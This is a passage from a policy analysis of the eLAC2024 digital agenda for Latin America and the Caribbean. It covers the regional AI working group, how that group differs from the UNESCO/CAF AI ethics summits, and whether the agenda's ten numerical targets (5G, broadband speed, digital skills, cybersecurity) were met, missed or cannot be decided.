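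There is little public detail about the group's meetings. At the November 2024 conference, AGESIC's Virginia Pardo gave the official account of progress under eLAC2024. ECLAC's *Informe de la Novena Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2025) reports her as saying that the four working groups had promoted cooperation and the exchange of experience. Its summary of her speech does not mention a particular AI workshop or any other AI product.

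Two days before that conference opened, officials could attend a day of sessions on AI governance, regulation and computing. ECLAC's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance Dialogues* lists these sessions as part of the alliance with the European Union, not as the group's work. Although they covered the right subject, they should count towards the fourth output only if the group helped to organise them.

### The separate summits on AI ethics

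UNESCO and CAF support a second regional process on AI, which runs alongside eLAC and has its own ministers' meetings and working group. The names and places overlap so much that it is easy to credit one process with the other's results.

| | eLAC | AI ethics summits |
|---|---|---|
| Main support | ECLAC | UNESCO and CAF |
| Origin of the AI group | Formed under eLAC2024 | Formed after the October 2023 summit |
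| Main task of the group | Four technical outputs | A regional roadmap on AI |
| "Montevideo Declaration" | November 2022, adopting eLAC2024 | October 2024, on AI ethics |
| "Santiago Declaration" | November 2024, adopting eLAC2026 | October 2023, on AI ethics |

The first summit met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023 and adopted the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) on ethical AI. It led to the working group in which governments drew up the *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024), meant to set priorities and guide technical help from UNESCO and CAF. Governments adopted the roadmap in Montevideo in October 2024. In the accompanying *Declaración Montevideo* (2024), they expressed interest in carrying out UNESCO's readiness assessment in every country in the region.

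Colombia held another ministerial meeting on AI in Cartagena in August 2024. The declaration published by its technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), lists 17 participants and recognises the Santiago process and its working group, which is the summits' group rather than eLAC's. The third ethics summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, and the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027. Twenty countries agreed to the plan, which includes an expert group on disinformation, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*.

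The two processes are linked mainly by institutions that take part in both. AGESIC helped coordinate eLAC's AI group and organised the second summit with UNESCO and CAF, according to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*. Chile's science ministry, another of the group's coordinators, was thanked at the first summit for its leadership, according to La Región Hoy. The same officials could easily have carried ideas from one process to the other.

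ILIA is another link between eLAC and the summits. CENIA says the index played a relevant role in the creation of a "working group for the ethics of AI", which, judging by its name, is the summits' group. If so, an eLAC-related product helped the ethics process, but that would not make the roadmaps achievements of eLAC2024. A summit session could count towards the eLAC group's fourth output, which called for coordination with other forums, only if there is evidence that the eLAC group took part as a group.

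### The AI group since November 2024

The AI group continued under eLAC2026. Llinás Vargas's slides from April 2026 list it with groups on the digital economy, meaningful connectivity and the Caribbean. The cybercrime group is no longer listed. The guide for public agencies is the only product the slides list under the AI group, and the clearest sign of activity since the group's first term ended.

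ECLAC published other work on AI in this period, though not necessarily as part of the group's work. CENIA and ECLAC jointly published ILIA 2025 in October 2025. At the São Paulo conference in December 2026, ECLAC presented five documents, including studies of AI adoption by companies and of high-performance computing, according to 24 Horas. None of the five titles refers to a map of AI in the public sector, the only planned output from 2024 that seems to have no regional product.

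Brazil now chairs the process, according to La Estrella de Panamá. If eLAC2028 keeps the rules of eLAC2026, the Presiding Officers will decide whether the AI group continues, and could ask it to finish the map.

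## How to check the targets and the progress reports

The ten targets at the end of eLAC2024 are the agenda's only numerical commitments, and none of them concerns AI, ethics or data governance. They are still worth checking because, if governments did not follow up on measurable promises, they probably took no more care over vaguer ones such as Goal 13. ECLAC's later figures indicate that the region met two of the targets and missed two, but are inconclusive on the other six.

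### What the targets require

The baselines and indicators below come from ECLAC's official report of the Montevideo conference. The last column gives the value each target implies for 2024.

| Target for 2024 | Baseline | Indicator | Implied value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% increase in the population covered by 5G | 4.5% (2020) | Share of the population covered | 9% |
| 70% internet penetration in homes | 66% (2021) | Share of homes with internet | 70% |
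| 78% mobile broadband penetration | 73% (2020) | Active mobile broadband subscriptions | 78% |
| 40% increase in fixed broadband speed | 76 Mbps (2022) | Download speed | 106.4 Mbps |
| 30% increase in mobile broadband speed | 31 Mbps (2022) | Download speed | 40.3 Mbps |
| Main transactional public services online in 50% of countries | 30% (2018) | Share of countries with these services online | 50%, or 17 of 33 countries |
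| 5% biennial increase in e-commerce companies | 20.5% (2018) | Share of companies that receive orders online | 23.7% or 35.5% |
| 40% of the population has basic digital skills | 30% (2020) | Share of the population | 40% |
| 10% of the population has advanced digital skills | 5% (2020) | Share of the population | 10% |
| 20 countries have a national cybersecurity strategy | 13 of 33 (2020) | Number of countries | 20 |

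Three of the values each take one multiplication to calculate. Doubling 5G coverage from 4.5% gives 9%. A 40% increase on 76 megabits per second (Mbps) is 76 × 1.4 = 106.4 Mbps, and a 30% increase on 31 Mbps is 31 × 1.3 = 40.3 Mbps. The region could meet the 5G target with 91% of people still lacking coverage, though the target is easy to misread as a promise to cover everyone.

The e-commerce target has two possible meanings. There are three two-year periods between 2018 and 2024. If the share of companies grows by 5% of its value in each period, it rises from 20.5% to 20.5 × 1.05³ = 23.7%. If it grows by five percentage points in each period, it reaches 20.5 + 15 = 35.5%. The first reading fits the rest of the list better, because the other three targets that use the word "increase" all mean growth relative to the baseline, but it is unclear from the agenda which one governments intended.

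The baselines for public services and e-commerce are also a problem because they date from 2018, before the pandemic pushed offices and shops online. Some of the progress measured from those baselines had probably happened before governments set the targets.

The targets are also based on "regional averages and available information", according to a note under the list, and an average can rise while some countries make no progress. A panel at the Montevideo conference heard that 50% of the region's people used mobile broadband. TeleSemana's *El Caribe tiene cobertura, pero la ecuación para dar el siguiente salto* (2026) cites figures from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, showing that only 41% of people in the Caribbean use mobile internet. Another 49% live within reach of a network but do not use it. The 41% figure is several years newer than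 the regional one, so the gap at the time of the conference may well have been wider.

### One target from source to verdict

The 5G target is a good one to work through, because the later figure looks decisive but has a complication.

1. **Find the target and its indicator.** The adopted text calls for a 100% increase in the share of the population covered by 5G networks, from 4.5% in 2020.
2. **Calculate the value.** The region needed 9% by 2024.
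3. **Look for a later figure on the same indicator.** The targets of the next agenda, eLAC2026, have baselines of their own, which ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025) reproduces. The one for 5G is 36% in 2023.
4. **Check which countries it covers.** A footnote limits the 36% to eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The old baseline has no list of countries, so the two figures may not be comparable.
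5. **Test whether this could change the answer.** Suppose that nobody in the other 25 countries had 5G coverage. If ECLAC gave every country equal weight, the regional average for 2023 would be 36 × 8 ÷ 33 = 8.7%, just short of the target. The eight countries would then have needed to reach a little over 37% in 2024. If ECLAC weighted countries by population, the regional figure would be at least 18%, because more than half of the region's people live in those eight countries.

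The region therefore met the target, unless 5G coverage stopped growing in 2024 and 25 countries had none. The same steps work for the other nine targets, though the results are often less satisfying.

### Met, missed or undecidable

| Target | Needed | Later ECLAC figure | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G coverage | 9% | 36% (2023), eight countries | **Met.** The margin is large enough to outweigh the change of countries |
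| Internet in homes | 70% | 66% (2023), fixed broadband only | **Undecidable.** The indicator changed |
| Mobile broadband penetration | 78% | None | **Undecidable.** eLAC2026 has no such target |
| Fixed broadband speed | 106.4 Mbps | 85 Mbps (2024) | **Missed.** Speed rose by 12%, not 40% |
| Mobile broadband speed | 40.3 Mbps | 28 Mbps (2024) | **Missed.** Speed fell by 10% |
| Public services online | 50% of countries | None | **Undecidable.** eLAC2026 uses a different measure |
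| E-commerce companies | 23.7% or 35.5% | 50% (2023) | **Undecidable.** Other ECLAC figures conflict with the 50% |
| Basic digital skills | 40% | 45% (2022) | **Met.** The share had passed 40% by 2022 |
| Advanced digital skills | 10% | 14% (2022), nine countries | **Undecidable.** The countries behind the old baseline are unknown |
| Cybersecurity strategies | 20 countries | 17 (2023) | **Undecidable.** The count is a year too early |

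After 5G, the clearest results are the missed targets for fixed broadband and mobile speed. Governments adopted eLAC2026 in November 2024, so fixed broadband would have had to become 25% faster in the last weeks of the year to reach 106.4 Mbps. Mobile speed oddly fell, which may partly reflect a change in how ECLAC measured it, since neither agenda gives its source. For 2026, governments set targets of 100 Mbps for fixed broadband and 33 Mbps for mobile, both lower than the missed targets.

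The conclusion about basic digital skills is less certain than the one about 5G. A rise from 30% to 45% in two years is very fast, and new surveys or a different set of countries could explain part of it. Still, ECLAC does not limit the 45% to particular countries, though it does limit the figure for advanced skills, so it is reasonable to accept the 45% until a better figure appears.

The 2023 figure of 66% for home internet access leaves out homes that rely on a mobile connection, so the share with any kind of internet was probably higher. When ECLAC launched its Digital Development Observatory, an online collection of statistics, it reported that 77% of urban households and 38% of rural ones had a connection. About four-fifths of the region's people live in towns and cities, which gives a regional figure of roughly 0.8 × 77 + 0.2 × 38 = 69.2%. That is within a point of 70%, so this rough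 estimate can't show whether the region met the target.

The 50% figure for e-commerce would meet the target on either reading. But the Observatory's first figures showed that 70% of micro, small and medium-sized businesses had no online presence at all, and in many countries these make up more than 98% of companies. If that held across the region, only about 31% of companies could have been online, let alone taking orders. The 50% figure may come from surveys that exclude the smallest firms. A true figure near 31% would meet the target on the first reading and miss it on the second, so the target's careless wording could change the result.

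Two of the unresolved targets should be fairly easy to check. For mobile broadband, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, publishes yearly subscription figures, though a person with two SIM cards can count twice. For cybersecurity, one can look for strategies that countries first adopted in 2024. Three would be enough to meet the target, provided that the 17 earlier ones still count.

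Progress on public services is harder to check. eLAC2026 replaced the old indicator with the number of countries that rise in a UN ranking of digital government, and 13 did so between 2022 and 2024. A country can rise because others fall, so the new indicator is weak evidence of whether its citizens can renew a licence online. The old target was also hard to check, because it did not define the "main" services.

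### Who was supposed to report

A measurement commission had the job of turning such figures into an assessment. ECLAC's *Comisión de medición en el marco del eLAC* (2024), a set of slides from March of that year, gives its general aim as making the region's technology statistics more available, more reliable and easier to compare. It also had four specific tasks:

- map the indicators relevant to the region's digital agenda
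- produce the monitoring report on eLAC2024
- encourage countries to produce comparable statistics
- provide a place to discuss technical positions on measurement for global summits

The commission's three members were ECLAC's unit for innovation and new technologies, Uruguay's AGESIC, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that studies internet use. They had the right expertise, but ECLAC and AGESIC were not outside judges of how well the agenda had gone, because ECLAC ran the eLAC process and AGESIC represented the country that chaired it.

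Governments adopted the targets before anyone had made sure that the data to check them would exist. By March 2024, 16 months after the Montevideo conference, the commission had finished checking which sources and databases existed, but it was still trying to secure indicators for all ten targets and to find out which countries planned new surveys that year. The monitoring report was listed under next steps.

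The Observatory was ECLAC's main new resource. Its public launch was on 15 February 2024 (ECLAC, 2024), though ECLAC elsewhere dates it to 2022, when a panel in Montevideo discussed the idea. It opened with support from the European Union and more than 100 indicators in 12 areas, one of them AI. *Observatorio de Desarrollo Digital* (Llinás and Jordán, 2024), the slides from the launch, lists ECLAC's duty to monitor the regional agenda as one of five reasons for creating the Observatory.

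The Observatory's AI figures cover investment and companies. Between 2010 and 2021, Latin America's total private investment in AI was at most 1.7% of the US total. Figures like these could have supported a target for the size of the AI industry, but checking the ethical half of Goal 13 would require examining how organisations use AI.

### The two progress reviews of 2024

Delegates from 14 countries met in Montevideo from 12 to 14 March 2024, mainly to prepare the agenda that would follow eLAC2024. More than nine months remained to act on the current agenda. ECLAC presented "qualitative and quantitative data" on the state of the eLAC2024 commitments, and participants reviewed the working groups and the measurement commission, according to ECLAC's press release *Delegates from 14 Countries in the Region and Other Actors Met* (2024). The press release does not give a result for any target.

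Virginia Pardo gave the final review in a speech at the Santiago conference in November. ECLAC calls the speech a "detailed report", but its one-paragraph summary contains no figures, and the annexes to the conference report do not include what she presented. According to the summary, she discussed the working groups and noted that a committee to measure progress now existed and that ECLAC had launched the Observatory. The committee is almost certainly the measurement commission under another name.

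The conference's agenda had no separate item for reviewing eLAC2024. ECLAC's position paper for the meeting, *Overcoming the Development Traps of Latin America and the Caribbean*, summarizes countries' digital strategies and makes recommendations for the period to 2026, but its abstract does not mention an assessment of the old targets. Governments then adopted new baselines that showed both speed targets had been missed, apparently without comparing the baselines with the old targets.

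### The missing monitoring report

The monitoring report that ECLAC promised does not appear to be public. ECLAC may have circulated it only among governments, or published it under a title that is hard to recognise. The closest substitute for an official assessment is the column of baselines in eLAC2026.

Two documents could be mistaken for the eLAC2024 report. *Monitoreo de la Agenda Digital para América Latina y el Caribe eLAC2018* (Patiño and Poveda, 2024) covers a much earlier agenda in 71 pages, which shows that ECLAC could produce a full report on one agenda. Its 2024 date comes from a library catalogue and may be when the library added the report. The same catalogue gives 2024 for *Datos y hechos sobre la transformación digital* (Patiño, Poveda and Rojas, 2024), a 49-page collection of indicators. Its title refers to the regional digital agenda without naming an edition, so readers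 would need to check its contents before treating it as the eLAC2024 report.

### Could eLAC2024 take credit for a result?

The official reviews of eLAC2024, like ECLAC's general case for the eLAC process, deal almost entirely with activities, such as forming groups, holding meetings and launching a website. A change in one of the ten indicators would be evidence of a result, but it would not show that the agenda caused the change.

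The figures for digital skills date from 2022, and governments adopted eLAC2024 in mid-November that year, so the agenda cannot have produced the rise they show. For 5G, almost two of the three years between the 2020 baseline and the 2023 figure came before the agenda. Governments influence 5G when they sell radio spectrum, but mobile companies decide how fast to build networks. To credit eLAC2024 with progress on 5G, one would need to show that it led a country to hold a spectrum auction earlier or on different terms.

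The same caution applies to the failures. Broadband speed depends on investment, competition and the number of people sharing a network, and the agenda had no budget and little influence over any of these.

One possible test is to compare the 13 countries that adopted eLAC2024 in Montevideo with the 20 that did not attend. If the first group improved faster after 2022, that would be weak evidence of an effect, since governments that send delegations to digital conferences may already care more about digital policy.

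Cybersecurity is the most promising area in which to look for the agenda's influence, because a national strategy is a government's own decision and has a date. The number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 13 in 2020 to 17 in 2023. A researcher could check which of the four new strategies came after November 2022, whether any mentions eLAC, and whether ECLAC or another eLAC body helped write it. One clear case of influence would be better evidence of the agenda's effect than the regional total.

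### Follow-up under eLAC2026

Follow-up has improved since 2024, though from a low starting point. Under the mechanism in eLAC2026, the Observatory is to help measure results. The measurement commission now monitors progress towards the agenda's objectives, according to *eLAC*, an ECLAC page on the Observatory's website. In April 2026, ECLAC (2026) listed the monitoring of eLAC2026 among its studies.

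24 Horas reported that ECLAC presented a document on the state of digital transformation at the São Paulo conference in December 2026. According to its title, the document tracks eLAC2026 and lays the basis for eLAC2028. It is also a sensible place to look for the missing 2024 figures.

The eLAC2026 targets are also clearer. They specify speeds in Mbps and replace the ambiguous e-commerce target with one of 52% of companies. Their baselines date from 2022 to 2024, and footnotes name the countries behind the figures for 5G and advanced skills. However, the new targets omit eLAC2024's call for separate figures for women and men on digital skills and internet access.

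Countries still have no duty to report on themselves. The national contact points' main tasks are to organise each country's participation, ensure that it is represented at meetings and find coordinators for the working groups. These tasks do not include supplying data on national progress. According to a note under the targets, the benchmarks are "regional rather than national", so a government that falls behind can still cite the regional average. National agendas are often hard to check too. The Observatory found that most countries have one, but that these agendas lack budgets and ways to evaluate them.
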